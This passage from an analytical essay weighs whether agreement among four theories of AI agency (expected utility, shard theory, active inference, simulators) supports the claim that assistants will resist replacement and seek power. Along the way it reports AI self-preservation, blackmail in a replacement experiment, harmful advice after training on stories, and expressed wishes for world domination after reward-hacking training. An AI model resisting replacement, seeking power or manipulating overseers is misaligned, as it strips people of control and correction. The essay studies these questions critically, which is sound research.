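Turner contributed to both the expected-utility and shard models, but this does not make the obstacle version of the shard argument depend on the assumption of an optimal policy. The power-seeking theorems assume that an AI system follows the best possible policy for its reward function, and Turner came to regard the focus on such policies as a mistake. The obstacle version does not need this assumption, because a shard formed by past reward can push the assistant to keep its position even if its policy is far from optimal.

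The assumption of a single agent is a less clear case. Janus points out that earlier theorists implicitly treated the policy and the agent as the same thing, and rejects this for GPT. But a simulator argument about one threatened character brings back much of that assumption. People often keep assumptions from a theory they set out to replace. Kulveit suspects that many alignment researchers have harmed their work by imagining what Yudkowsky would say about it, because this pushes them toward a crude version of his concepts. If Kulveit is right, an error could spread through the field in ways that citations don't show.

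### Which models a forum keeps

Selection can weaken the evidence even if the models share no errors. Suppose, as before, that a model supports C with probability 0.9 if C is true and 0.3 if C is false. Suppose also that a forum whose members worry about AI risk keeps every model that supports C, but only one in ten of those that don't. If C is true, a kept model supports C with probability 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1), or about 0.99. If C is false, the probability is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 · 0.1), or about 0.81. The likelihood ratio for each kept model falls from 3 to about 1.22, and for four agreeing models it falls from 81 to about 2.2. If the forum keeps half of the models that don't support C, the ratio for four is still about 18.

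The remedy is to find the discarded models. If people had proposed eight models, and the four we never heard of didn't support C, the likelihood ratio for all eight would be (0.9/0.3)⁴ · (0.1/0.7)⁴, or about 0.03, which is roughly 30 to 1 against C.

The forums show some signs of selection, but not all of it favors worry. Kulveit said that the earlier post had not fitted opinions on LessWrong at the time, and that writers there get more credit for reinventing an idea under a new name than for pointing to existing research. TurnTrout describes worrying about upvotes and about winning arguments. These pressures favor novelty and skill in debate, but another favors worry. Pope cites the economist Robin Hanson's observation that small groups with surprising beliefs develop their own language, which skeptical outsiders seldom bother to learn. Outsiders who doubt C may then never write down a model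 that could compete with these four.

However, Pope and Turner put forward shard theory partly to dispute what people on the forums believed. Their posts in the *Shard Theory* series include *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* and *Reward is not the optimization target*. *Reward is not the optimization target* disputes a common expectation about reinforcement learning and has the highest score in the series, at 378 points. Pope has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 5% and published a long list of objections to Yudkowsky's arguments. One reader ranked the main shard theory post among the most important ever on LessWrong because it cast doubt on the case for existential risk from misaligned AI.

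These scores are good evidence that readers didn't bury dissent, but they don't cover models that nobody posted or writers who left. According to Turner's LessWrong profile, Turner has largely stopped posting there and now works at Google DeepMind. But Turner gives other reasons for stopping work on shard theory, including burnout and a preference for experiments, and Team Shard continues as a MATS group under Turner and Cloud. Selection by the forums also can't explain why expected-utility theory or active inference exists. It could only have affected which outside theories alignment researchers took up and what they concluded from them.

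A model provides stronger evidence for a conclusion if its supporters set out to dispute that conclusion and the model led them to it anyway. In the same illustration, suppose the forum keeps every model that disputes C and only half of those that support it. Four surviving models that all support C then have a ratio of about 460. Shard theory provides this stronger evidence only for conclusions that shard theorists drew themselves. In the comments under the main post, Turner expected unaligned AI systems to tend to deceive people, but he did not assume that AI systems start out deceptive or would probably become so. His comment supports a conditional claim about AI systems whose goals already conflict with ours. It does not support C itself, which also requires the assistant's task shard to outbid its deference shard.

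## Shared intuitions from human psychology and reinforcement learning

Theorists who have never read one another can still make the same mistake if they reason from the same example. For theories of agents, that example is usually a human or another animal. When an AI assistant learns it will be replaced, for instance, people naturally picture an employee about to lose a job. If AI systems differ from people in a way that matters for C, models that rely on the comparison may all be wrong for the same reason.

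A comparison with people may only have suggested a model, or it may still be part of the reason to believe it. We can tell which by asking whether the model's argument for C would be weaker if the claim about people were false. If so, the argument of every other model that relies on the same comparison would be weaker too. Otherwise, the comparison doesn't make the model less independent.

The expected-utility model does well on this test. It idealizes human choice, and people often fall short of the ideal. In the 1950s the economist Maurice Allais pointed out that many people prefer a guaranteed million to a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing, yet prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. No expected-utility maximizer has both preferences. Alignment researchers kept the model anyway because they defend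 it on the grounds that competent systems avoid exploitation. Bales found faults in that argument, but the argument doesn't depend on how people behave.

Active inference began as a theory of brains, but part of it applies to language models whatever neuroscientists conclude about the cortex, because developers train these models to reduce prediction error. The argument for C, however, depends on the AI system having an expectation it can't revise, and the standard examples of such expectations are ones that evolution fixed in animals, such as body temperature. If animals turned out to have no such expectations, we would have little reason to look for one in a language model.

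The simulator view is connected to people in another way, because they wrote most of the text the networks learn from. That text would still be full of characters who fight for their lives even if neuroscientists abandoned every current theory of the brain. Shard theory relies on the comparison with people more than the other three models do.

### How a baby learns to seek juice

Shard theory makes three assumptions about the human brain. The first is that most of its circuits start out with more or less random connections, though genes hardwire some reflexes and reward circuits. The second is that the brain learns by predicting its own input (self-supervised learning). The third is that it also learns by reinforcement, so whatever led to a reward becomes more likely to happen again.

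Pope and Turner illustrate this with a baby and a pouch of juice, and *Shard Theory* gives much the same example with a lollipop. At first the baby moves almost at random. Eventually some juice reaches its tongue, and a hardwired circuit responds to the sugar with reward. The brain then strengthens the computations that were just active, such as reaching out when the pouch is in view. At this stage the baby has little more than a reflex. Meanwhile, the baby builds a model of the world by predicting what it will see and feel, and in this model the pouch still exists when it is out of sight. Reinforcement can now strengthen turning around to look for the pouch, and later whole plans for getting juice. The baby now has a juice shard, which steers toward juice rather than toward reward itself.

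The arithmetic is simple for a single action. Let *p* be the probability that the baby grabs the pouch when it sees it, and let *z* = log[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. After a grab that earns reward *R*, a standard rule from reinforcement learning changes *z* by

Δ*z* = α · *R* · (1 − *p*)

where α sets the speed of learning. If α and *R* are both 1 and *p* starts at 0.1, three rewarded grabs raise it to 0.21, 0.37 and 0.53. *R* appears in the rule that changes the baby, but it need not appear in anything the baby computes when it decides to grab.

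The three assumptions arguably fit a language model better than they fit a baby. A new network's weights are random, pre-training is self-supervised prediction, and post-training uses reinforcement. Shard theorists still rely on the human case because the assumptions don't determine what kind of values will result, and people are our best example of the result. AXRP described shard theory as a perspective that focuses on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. People end up with friendships, tastes and principles that conflict, so perhaps AI systems will also develop conflicting values.

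This is somewhat circular. *Shard Theory* recommends understanding all intelligent deep systems, including brains, in terms of machine learning. So ideas from machine learning shaped an account of people, which now supports predictions about machine learning. The account may be true, but its fit with human behavior would be stronger evidence if psychologists had developed it without computers in mind.

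### What genes contribute

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller criticized shard theory's assumption of random connections. Geneticists compare identical and fraternal twins to estimate heritability, the share of the differences between people that genetic differences account for. Miller cites a 2015 analysis of 17,804 traits in more than 14 million pairs of twins, which found an average heritability of 49% and usually little effect of growing up in the same family. The heritability of political values is about 40%. Miller concludes that shard theory revives the idea of the mind as a blank slate.

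Shard theorists replied that Miller had misread the assumption, which concerns local wiring. Genes could still set how quickly a region of the brain learns or how its connections tend to form, and so influence people's values without specifying them directly. The reply is reasonable but limited, and Miller acknowledges that heritability doesn't explain how a trait develops. If some babies inherit a stronger response to sugar, a taste for juice will be heritable even though every baby has to learn to seek it. But the twin studies do show that genes, which neural networks lack, affect what people end up learning.

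The fear of death is the important case for C. Turner and Kulveit disagree about whether evolution could have built it in. If it did, the fact that people cling to life is weak evidence about a network that evolution never shaped. If people learn the fear from ordinary prediction and reward, a trained network might learn something like it.

Lawrence Chan, who summarized shard theory in nine theses, thinks it could be right about AI systems even if it is wrong about people, because neural networks start with less built in than brains do. But Chan also thinks that being wrong about people would badly damage the theory's credibility, which suggests that the case for it still rests partly on the comparison with people.

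Suppose shard theory and active inference both rely on a comparison with human drives, and there is a 40% chance that this comparison misleads both. In the earlier illustration, their combined likelihood ratio is then 1.95. If the other two models are independent, the ratio for all four is 1.95 × 9, or about 18, instead of the 81 it would be if all four were independent. If the chance is only 1%, the ratio is about 74, so sharing the comparison weakens the evidence only slightly when the comparison is very likely to be sound.

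### Two views of reward

Reinforcement learning also owes much to animals. In the 1890s the psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that they could open by, for example, pulling a loop. Over many trials the cats dropped their useless movements and pulled the loop sooner. Thorndike's law of effect holds that an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response in a situation if satisfaction followed it there before. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published an equation for how animals learn to expect food after a signal. For a single signal it reduces to

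Δ*V* = α(λ − *V*)

*V* is the strength of the expectation, λ is the strength that the food can support, and α sets the speed of learning. The animal learns only as long as the food surprises it. In the 1980s, the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed related equations into learning methods for machines. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like the error term in one of these methods. Reinforcement learning therefore resembles the brain partly because its methods developed from models of animal learning, although the dopamine recordings could have failed to match them.

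The field's other root is optimal control, a branch of engineering mathematics. In the 1950s Richard Bellman showed how to calculate the best sequence of decisions by working backward from the end. In this tradition, reward is the quantity to maximize, whereas in Thorndike's work with cats it is an event that changes the animal.

Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* takes a position close to Thorndike's. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it would reliably choose reward without the task (such as the pleasure of pizza without any pizza) over the task without reward. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. The robot may eventually understand what the button does, but the button presses have strengthened computations about trash. A robot that cares about trash has no obvious reason to seize the button, and might avoid doing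 so because seizing it would make the robot stop caring about trash.

Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for reward itself, in answer to the usual reply that training selects for high reward. If the goal of a maze is the only red object in it, training favors agents that seek red objects just as much as it favors agents that seek reward. Some theorems show that a learning method must converge to the reward-maximizing policy, but they assume exploration so thorough that a person who had to explore that way would eventually travel across the world to try cocaine.

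Turner later limited the essay to methods that learn a policy directly and do not plan with a model of the environment. The essay leaves open what happens when training starts from a language model. That question turned out to matter because a language model learns about reward from text before any reinforcement begins. Turner has since withdrawn an argument that thoughts about reward would come too late to be strengthened. In a 2024 experiment at Anthropic, Claude almost never tampered with its reward, but that is weak evidence about later systems trained with far more reinforcement learning.

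Chan instead objects that training on more varied tasks should more strongly favor agents that represent reward and pursue it. Red objects may accompany reward in one set of mazes, but hardly anything accompanies reward across mazes, programming tasks and essays. Chan adds that much of the case against this view rests on an analogy with humans that may not hold for AI systems.

The dispute affects how an AI system would come to resist replacement. A reward optimizer resists because it expects no further reward after it is replaced. A system of the kind Turner describes resists only if past reward strengthened something that replacement threatens. The expected-utility and shard models could reach C in these two ways, and they would then agree on almost nothing except that training rewards are the main source of what an AI system wants. Even that is doubtful for a language model, because much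 of what it does is learned from text.

### The case for treating assistants as human-like

The best defense of comparing AI systems with people starts from their training data. Marks and colleagues recommend anthropomorphic reasoning about the Assistant because the network builds this character from the real and fictional people in that data. If they are right, human psychology is relevant to AI assistants because it helped cause their behavior. It would then be about as harmless for several models of AI to rely on human psychology as for two microscopes to rely on wave optics.

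Marks and colleagues treat each training example as evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. Suppose the network gives the Assistant a 95% chance of being a conscientious programmer, a 4% chance of being careless and a 1% chance of being malicious, and suppose these characters leave a security hole in 1%, 20% and 50% of their programs. After two training examples with security holes, the probabilities become about 2%, 38% and 60% by Bayes' theorem. This would explain why, in experiments, language models trained to write insecure code began to express a wish to harm people. If the user asks for insecure code in the training examples, a conscientious programmer would write it too, so the examples are not evidence about character. Language models trained that way did not become broadly malicious. Marks and colleagues think the claim that training does nothing except update such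 probabilities goes further than the evidence supports.

Marks and colleagues report other signs that AI models reuse human concepts. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model that ran a vending business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. Researchers also found a direction in the activations of several networks that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional people. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that simple probes detect emotional content equally well in networks with and without post-training. Marks and colleagues warn that researchers may find reused human concepts mostly because those are the easiest to recognize.

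*Story Imprinting* (2026) tested the influence of human characters directly by training GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people who give advice. In 100 of the stories, someone insults the adviser, who then starts giving subtly harmful advice. After training, the AI assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user turned rude and in none where the user stayed polite. A version trained only on harmless stories did so in 0.9% of the rude conversations. In another experiment, the stories showed through body language alone that a character disliked spreadsheets, and the assistant became less willing to choose spreadsheet tasks.

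The assistant picked up more habits from characters who resembled it. If helpful characters had one odd habit and dismissive characters another, it tended to adopt the helpful characters' habit. In preliminary tests, stories about AI characters had no significantly greater effect than stories about humans. *Story Imprinting* also describes earlier work by Grosse and colleagues, who estimated which training documents most influenced a language model's statement that it didn't want to be shut down. One of the most influential documents was about a person struggling to survive in a desert.

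This is good evidence that human stories can affect what an AI assistant does, including in situations like the one in C, but weaker evidence for C itself. Employees who learn that they are about to lose their jobs may complain, but few resort to blackmail, and many train their successors. If the Assistant resembles a helpful professional, anthropomorphic reasoning should lead us to expect it to help with a handover more often than to make threats. Marks and colleagues expect a character who dislikes answering harmful requests to also dislike retraining that would make it comply, but such a character might not resist the retraining.

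The defense supports the simulator view, which gets its human material from text. It doesn't support the idea that a network forms values as a baby does, or that it has fixed expectations like those that keep an animal warm. An assistant could sound human because it learned from human writing, even if brains and networks learned in entirely different ways.

### When human expectations shape the evidence

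Kulveit, in an essay written with Claude Opus 4, argues that we apply assumptions about human selfhood to AI systems, where they needn't hold. Humans have one body and one continuous life, so they fear death and keep their interests separate from other people's. A network that runs many conversations has no obvious need for these traits. It may acquire them anyway, because a language model infers from a conversation what kind of character the other person expects, and adapts. People therefore tend to find what they look for, whether that is an individual with stable goals or answers that depend on context. These conversations then enter the training data of later language models, which learn to behave in the same way.

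This is a serious problem for anyone who counts observations as separate support for each agent model. A shard theorist and an expected-utility theorist may each find confirmation in the same AI system because of how they approach it, much as Fitz-James's chemical preservative produced the mesosomes seen under the microscope. Kulveit suspects that when a scenario reads like the plot of an AI safety paper, the AI takes on a matching character. The blackmail experiment's scenarios, set in fictional companies, may well have read that way.

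Kulveit's argument undermines the inference from a human-like reaction in one setting to a stable human-like drive that would appear in every setting. The behavior is still real, even when an assistant sends a threat because the situation resembles a story. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) discusses another reason for caution, the hypothesis that post-training builds the assistant from fragments of many speakers. If so, the assistant may lack the consistency of any one person.

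### After long reinforcement learning

Marks and colleagues limit their defense of the model. They leave open whether there is any agency behind the persona, and they expect human characters to be a worse guide if developers train AI systems for work that no person does, such as interpreting industrial sensors or running hundreds of factories at once. But in February 2026 they wrote that the model hadn't seemed to become less useful during 2025, even though post-training grew substantially that year.

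Reinforcement learning has already moved the wording of language models' reasoning away from the human text they started with. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) discusses training that rewards only a final answer that a program can check. A model that learns by imitating written examples of reasoning can't drift far from human language. When only the answer counts, nothing keeps the reasoning in ordinary language, and the newest models increasingly use odd vocabulary and ungrammatical constructions that readers struggle to follow. This doesn't imply that the models also have odd goals.

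*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona account for current AI systems but argues that it will fail for superintelligent ones. The training text contains no real superintelligence, so the network would have to extrapolate how a superintelligent Assistant behaves. Long reinforcement on programming and mathematics would guide that extrapolation, but people don't refine their values by solving millions of programming problems. A reader replied that the network would never suddenly have to guess, and that motives strengthened throughout training would probably persist. Developers could also reward the character directly. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) proposes that rewarding the traits of a good assistant may improve behavior across many kinds of task.

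More reinforcement learning therefore makes human characters a less reliable source for the simulator view. But it strengthens the obstacle version of the shard argument, which assumes only that reward reinforces whatever led to it. For an AI system that has spent most of its training getting past obstacles, that argument hardly depends on the example of the baby.

### Approaches that use neither source

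Statistical learning theory studies how well any rule that fits a sample will do on new cases, and it makes no assumptions about brains or rewards. Suppose a training method chooses from a finite set of *N* rules and finds one that makes no mistakes in *m* randomly drawn situations. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rule's error rate in further situations from the same source is at most

(ln *N* + ln(1/δ)) / *m*

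If each rule fits in 1,000 bits, then *N* is 2¹⁰⁰⁰. With δ = 0.01 and 100,000 training situations, the error rate is at most about 0.7%. (For a large network, *N* is so big that this simple bound is useless, and theorists need subtler ones.) If notices of replacement make up 0.5% of all situations, the assistant could respond to every notice with a threat and stay within the bound. If the notices never occur in training, the theory guarantees nothing about them. The theory implies neither C nor its opposite, but it explains why good behavior in training can't rule C out.

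Reasoning about selection comes somewhat closer to supporting C. Suppose a company tries to replace all its AI systems every month, and 1% of new systems resist. If resistance never works, 1% of the systems in use will be resisters. If it works 90% of the time, resisters will accumulate until they make up about 9%, even if no system becomes more inclined to resist. This supports a weaker claim than C, that resistance will be more common among AI systems in use than among new ones. It also assumes that resistance works and that the company keeps drawing new systems from the same source. A company that notices the surviving resisters can change how it trains their successors, just as breeders can stop breeding from aggressive dogs.

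## What the agreement is worth in one case

The claim that capable AI systems will tend to seek power is a good test case because people have derived it from all four models. Alignment researchers often count resisting replacement, which preserves a system's ability to act, as a kind of power-seeking, along with acquiring resources and keeping options open. We can judge how many separate arguments there are by tracing each derivation back to its premises.

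In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad distinguishes several versions of the power-seeking claim. The weakest is only that power would help agents with a wide range of goals. A stronger version is that many agents will actually pursue power, and the strongest is that they will pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but concern for other people, fairness and the law would keep Thorstad from robbing a bank to get it. The power-seeking claim is usually meant as a claim about what AI systems will pursue, so showing that power is useful isn't enough to establish it.

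### Theorems about optimal policies

The expected-utility model has the most rigorous derivation. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which contains the measure of power described earlier, proves that in many environments most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows why with a simplified version of Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can finish with a cherry or an apple. Suppose these three endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 points in some order. Death is worth 10 in two of the six possible orders, so surviving is best in the other four. If there were 1,000 other endings, all of different value, death would be best in only one of every 1,001 orders. Being switched off is likewise a single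 ending, while staying on leads to many.

The proof makes demanding assumptions. One agent acts in a finite environment that it observes completely, and it follows the best possible policy. For the result about shutdown, that policy maximizes average reward over an unlimited future. The environment must also have a certain symmetry, in which the options on one side include a copy of those on the other. The claim about "most reward functions" counts every reordering of the rewards equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

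Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption of optimality. They call a decision procedure retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. If every setting that leads to death has *n* counterparts of its own that lead to survival, then at least *n* times as many settings lead to survival as to death. The procedure can be an optimizer or a random choice among the outcomes. But if a random chooser counts as seeking power, then "seeking power" means only that the system tends to end up where there are more options, a much weaker claim than that it works to get them.

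*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) extends the theorems to trained agents that face shutdown in a new situation. If shutdown never came up in training, we can swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for another state outside the training data, and the rewards the agent earned in training will fit both reward functions equally well. The swap tends to favor staying on, because an agent can collect reward repeatedly in a state where it can remain, but only once for being shut down. If the reward at each step counts 1% less than at the step before, a reward of 1 per step is worth 100 in total, so the reward for shutdown would have to exceed 100 for the agent to prefer it.

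*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) proves a more general version for expected-utility maximizers whose final goals we know nothing about. Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that agents pursue power by default, but warns that it may predict little, because we often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power unless we know what it wants. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

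All these results depend on how we weight the possible goals. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers, whereas we want to know what will happen given designers' choices. Suppose developers have a 95% chance of producing a system that accepts shutdown, and otherwise get one of the six orders from the Pac-Man example at random. The probability that the system avoids shutdown is then 0.05 × 2/3, or about 3%. Even with 1,000 endings other than shutdown, it is just under 5%. The dispute is about the 95% figure, which the theorems don't address.

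### Shards that take control

One thesis of shard theory is that agentic shards will eventually take control of an AI system. An agentic shard pursues a goal strategically in every context, whereas many other shards are little more than reflexes. For example, a person's health shard can steer them away from the candy store. The candy shard then never activates, so reinforcement never strengthens it.

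A toy model shows how quickly this could work. Suppose two shards have strengths *s*₁ and *s*₂, and the system follows the first with probability

exp(*s*₁) / [exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂)]

If both shards have strength 0, each decides half the time. If reinforcement then raises only the agentic shard's strength to 5, the other shard decides less than 1% of the time.

But this is power over the network's decisions, not over the world. An agentic shard for following instructions could win the same competition, and the system would then give up power whenever its operator asked. To reach the power-seeking claim, we must again borrow the expected-utility premise and add that resources and influence help achieve the winning shard's goal.

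*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes another way training could strengthen dangerous goals. A policy with broad, misaligned goals would behave well in training as long as it expected supervisors to penalize anything else. The reward for good behavior would then reinforce the goals behind it. After deployment, the policy would seek power more directly. This is a plausible account of how such goals could survive training, but it assumes the system already has lasting goals, and it also relies on the premise that many goals give a reason to seek power.

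### Active inference as instrumental convergence

One argument from active inference is that instrumental convergence and the minimization of expected free energy are the same thing. It concerns an agent with fixed preferences that plans for an open-ended future. To keep its observations close to its preferences, the agent has to predict further ahead and carry out its plans more reliably. Knowledge, skill and influence over its surroundings help with both, whatever its preferences are.

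Much of this follows from a simple fact about the best member of a set. Let *A* be the plans an agent has now, let *B* contain all of those and some more, and let *G* be expected free energy. Then

min *G* over *B* ≤ min *G* over *A*

max EU over *B* ≥ max EU over *A*

Having more plans to choose from can't make the best one worse. The two lines of argument apply this fact to two quantities that, as we saw, largely coincide when the preferences come from a utility function. Neither line implies that an agent will give something up to get extra options. An agent whose preferences rule out deception will do without options it can get only by deceiving its operator. The argument also depends on the premise that advanced AI systems will be active-inference agents with preferences of this kind, which nobody has established.

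*Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs* describes a feedback loop through which a language model makes the world more like its predictions. The loop doesn't require fixed preferences, and Kulveit and rosehadshar stress that the model doesn't have to be an agent or have instrumental goals either. But the loop isn't clearly power-seeking, because a model can change the world to fit a prediction without gaining the ability to do other things.

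### Characters that seek power

On the simulator view, an AI system seeks power when the character it is simulating would. Human writing is full of people, companies, governments and fictional machines that seek power. According to Anthropic's *persona selection model*, which briefly presents the view set out by Marks and colleagues, human-like behavior seems to be the default result of training, and Anthropic wouldn't know how to train an assistant that lacked it. According to a reader's notes, persona-garden-patch's *Anthropic (2026) The Persona Selection Model*, training a Claude model to cheat on programming tasks led it to express a desire for world domination, just as training on insecure code led language models to express a wish to harm people.

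This derivation doesn't require power to be useful to the AI system. People seek power and write about seeking it partly because it is useful to them, but the network only has to continue the pattern. The pattern also limits how much power-seeking we should expect. Thorstad observes that most people want to be paid, far fewer would rob a bank, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. The Assistant might ask for a larger budget if the network models it on a helpful professional, but it would try to take over only if the network cast it as a villain. The simulator view therefore agrees with the other three models that AI systems will seek power, but agrees less with them about how much.

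### The premises that recur

| Premise | Optimal policies | Agentic shards | Active inference | Simulacra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent makes the choices | Yes | Yes, through one planner | Yes | Yes, the character |
| Its goal is a lasting internal state | Not for the proof, but for predictions | Yes | Yes | No |
| It looks far ahead | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| More control helps with most goals | Proved from the environment's structure | Yes | Yes | No |
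| Nothing outweighs the gain from power | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The training text is full of power-seekers | No | No | No | Yes |

Three of the derivations combine a lasting goal, a long future and the usefulness of control, and differ mainly in where the goal comes from. The long future is easy to overlook. Turner and colleagues show that if an agent cares only about its next step, and each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, then by their measure it has no reason to prefer the side with more options. An AI system whose goals extend only to the end of a ten-minute task would have much less use for power than the theorem about average reward suggests.

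The derivations in all four columns assume that nothing outweighs the gain, much as the derivations of resistance to replacement did. The theorems do so by counting all reorderings of the rewards equally. The other three leave out anything that would favor human control, whether a strong deference shard, a fixed preference or a character who would turn down power.

Thorstad disputes this premise. When asked to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, GPT-4o refused to consider giving everyone tumors to speed up the research, and said its goal would be to save lives and prevent suffering. This is good evidence against the old picture of a machine too simple to understand what people mean, but weak evidence about what an AI system would do in the middle of a long task, because answering a moral question is easier than giving up something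 useful. Still, the premise is open to serious doubt and comes close to stating the conclusion, and shared premises of that kind do the most harm to an argument from agreement.

### Removing an assumption

Suppose an AI system consists of 200 separate conversations instead of a single agent. The theorem about optimal policies then applies at most to each conversation, and if each one ends within the hour, there is little time for power to be useful. The shard derivation assumes a single planner for agentic shards to capture, and here there isn't one. Active inference and the simulator view can both describe a group instead of an individual. The simulator derivation therefore still largely holds, but to accept the active-inference one we would need evidence that the group has stable preferences.

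Turner and Tadepalli's result also still holds. It only requires a procedure that takes settings and produces probabilities of outcomes, so the procedure could be a committee or a crowd.

Suppose instead that there is one agent, but its goals are patterns in its behavior rather than internal states. The shard derivation then fails. The version of active inference with fixed preferences also fails, unless those preferences only describe how the system behaves. The theorem about optimal policies remains true but is hard to apply, because we have no particular reason to expect the system to follow the same reward function in new situations.

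Retargetability again survives, because it is a property of the training process, while power-seeking is a property of the policy that training produces. The simulator derivation and the feedback loop also survive, because neither requires a lasting goal.

These three arguments still hold after both removals, but they support weaker conclusions. Retargetability implies that most settings of a training process lead to more options, but not which setting developers will choose. The feedback loop implies that the world will drift toward a model's predictions. The simulator view implies that some characters will seek power when a network runs them. None of them alone implies that capable AI systems will generally pursue power, and the arguments that do imply it share most of their premises with one another.

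### The effective number of models

We can put a rough number on this. Suppose *n* models each estimate some quantity, their errors all have variance σ², and the average correlation between the errors of two models is ρ. The average of the *n* estimates then has an error with variance

σ² · [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] / *n*

The average of *m* independent models would have an error with variance σ²/*m*. If we set the two expressions equal and solve for *m*, we get the effective number of models:

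*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

The last column of the next table continues the earlier example, in which support from one model has a likelihood ratio of 3. Each entry is 3 raised to the power of the effective number. This formula is exact if the errors are normally distributed with equal correlations and all the models support the claim equally strongly.

| Average correlation ρ | Effective number for four models | Likelihood ratio |
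|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 81 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 5.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |

Adding more models helps little, because the effective number stays below 1/ρ however many we use. That limit is 5 when ρ is 0.2 and 2 when ρ is 0.5.

We can estimate ρ for the power-seeking claim by averaging the correlations of the six pairs of models. Expected utility and active inference use nearly the same calculation here, so 0.9 seems fair. Shard theory relies on the usefulness of power in its last step but has its own account of how goals form, which suggests about 0.6 with each of those two. The simulator view shares little with the other three beyond the premise that nothing outweighs the gain, which suggests about 0.3 with each. The average is 0.5, so the four models amount to about 1.6 independent ones.

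The six figures are judgments, and someone else could reasonably choose others. The four models would count as 2 independent models if the average were 0.33, and as 1.3 if it were 0.7. They would count as more than three only if the average were below about 0.11, which is hard to reconcile with the table of premises.

The formula also gives every model equal weight. If three models were exact copies and the fourth were fully independent, there would be two separate arguments, but the average correlation would be 0.5 and the effective number only 1.6, because the copied argument would be counted three times. Weighting the models properly would give the full 2. With the six figures above, the best weighting raises the effective number only from 1.6 to 1.7, and the simulator view gets the most weight.

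The analysis above applies to errors that vary smoothly. The formula never gives a value below 1, but if all four models share a doubtful assumption, their agreement can be worth less than the support of a single sound model.

### What climate scientists can measure

Climate scientists face the same problem but have better data. Dozens of models project future warming, and reports often average them as if each were independent. Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, grouped models by how similar their simulated temperatures or rainfall were. Models were strongly alike if they came from the same institution, used versions of the same atmospheric component, or were successive versions of one model. In a follow-up on the next generation, Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013) found that most models were strongly tied to their predecessors and that some also shared ideas and code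 with other models.

Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, measured the dependence between climate models. They compared 24 models with observations from 1979 to 1999, using 35 quantities such as rainfall, wind and surface temperature. For each quantity, they mapped each model's errors and correlated the maps between models. The average correlation between two models ranged from about 0.2 to 0.6, depending on the quantity.

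Pennell and Reichler removed the error that all 24 models shared and found that the models amounted to about 7.5 or 9 independent ones, depending on the method. One more model of the same kind would then have added 1% to 1.5% to the information in the set, compared with 4.2% if the models had been independent. With the shared error left in, one of the two methods gave only three or four independent models. This lower figure is the relevant one for an argument from agreement, because a shared error makes models agree on something false.

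Their lower figure comes from the eigenvalues λ of the table of correlations, as (Σλ)² / Σλ². If all correlations equal ρ, this equals *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ²]. It measures how varied the errors are, whereas the formula for averages measures how well they cancel. Four models with correlations of 0.5 would count as 2.3 on this measure and 1.6 on the other, so we shouldn't compare the figures directly.

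In all nine pairs of models with significantly similar errors, the two models came from the same center or shared code. But when Pennell and Reichler dropped six of these models, the effective number rose by less than 10%. Most of the dependence seemed to come from similarities across the whole set. If agent models are at all like this, the personal links between shard theorists and other alignment researchers may matter less than the premises that all four models share.

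More recently, Kuma, Bender and Jönsson sorted climate models by the shared development history of their code in *Climate Model Code Genealogy and its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity*. Their family tree covers 167 models, according to Eos, and 114 of them belong to the main international comparison projects.

Nobody can measure ρ for the four agent models in this way. A climate model produces a temperature for every point on a map, and researchers can check those temperatures against thermometer readings. The agent models are largely verbal, so two people who apply shard theory to the same AI system may predict different things, and it isn't clear which prediction's error would count as the theory's. The agent models also have no code to compare. Above all, the power-seeking claim is partly about AI systems that don't exist yet, so there are no observations from which to calculate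 an error.

Even a good effort would leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose researchers derived a numerical prediction from each model for each of 20 behavioral tests, and two models' errors had a correlation of 0.5. With so few tests, the 95% confidence interval for the true correlation would run from about 0.07 to 0.77. If all six pairs were like this one, the effective number of independent models could be from 1.2 to 3.3. The tests would also have to resemble the situation in the claim, since two models' errors can be similar for short tasks but different for months of autonomous work.

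### Disagreement on other questions

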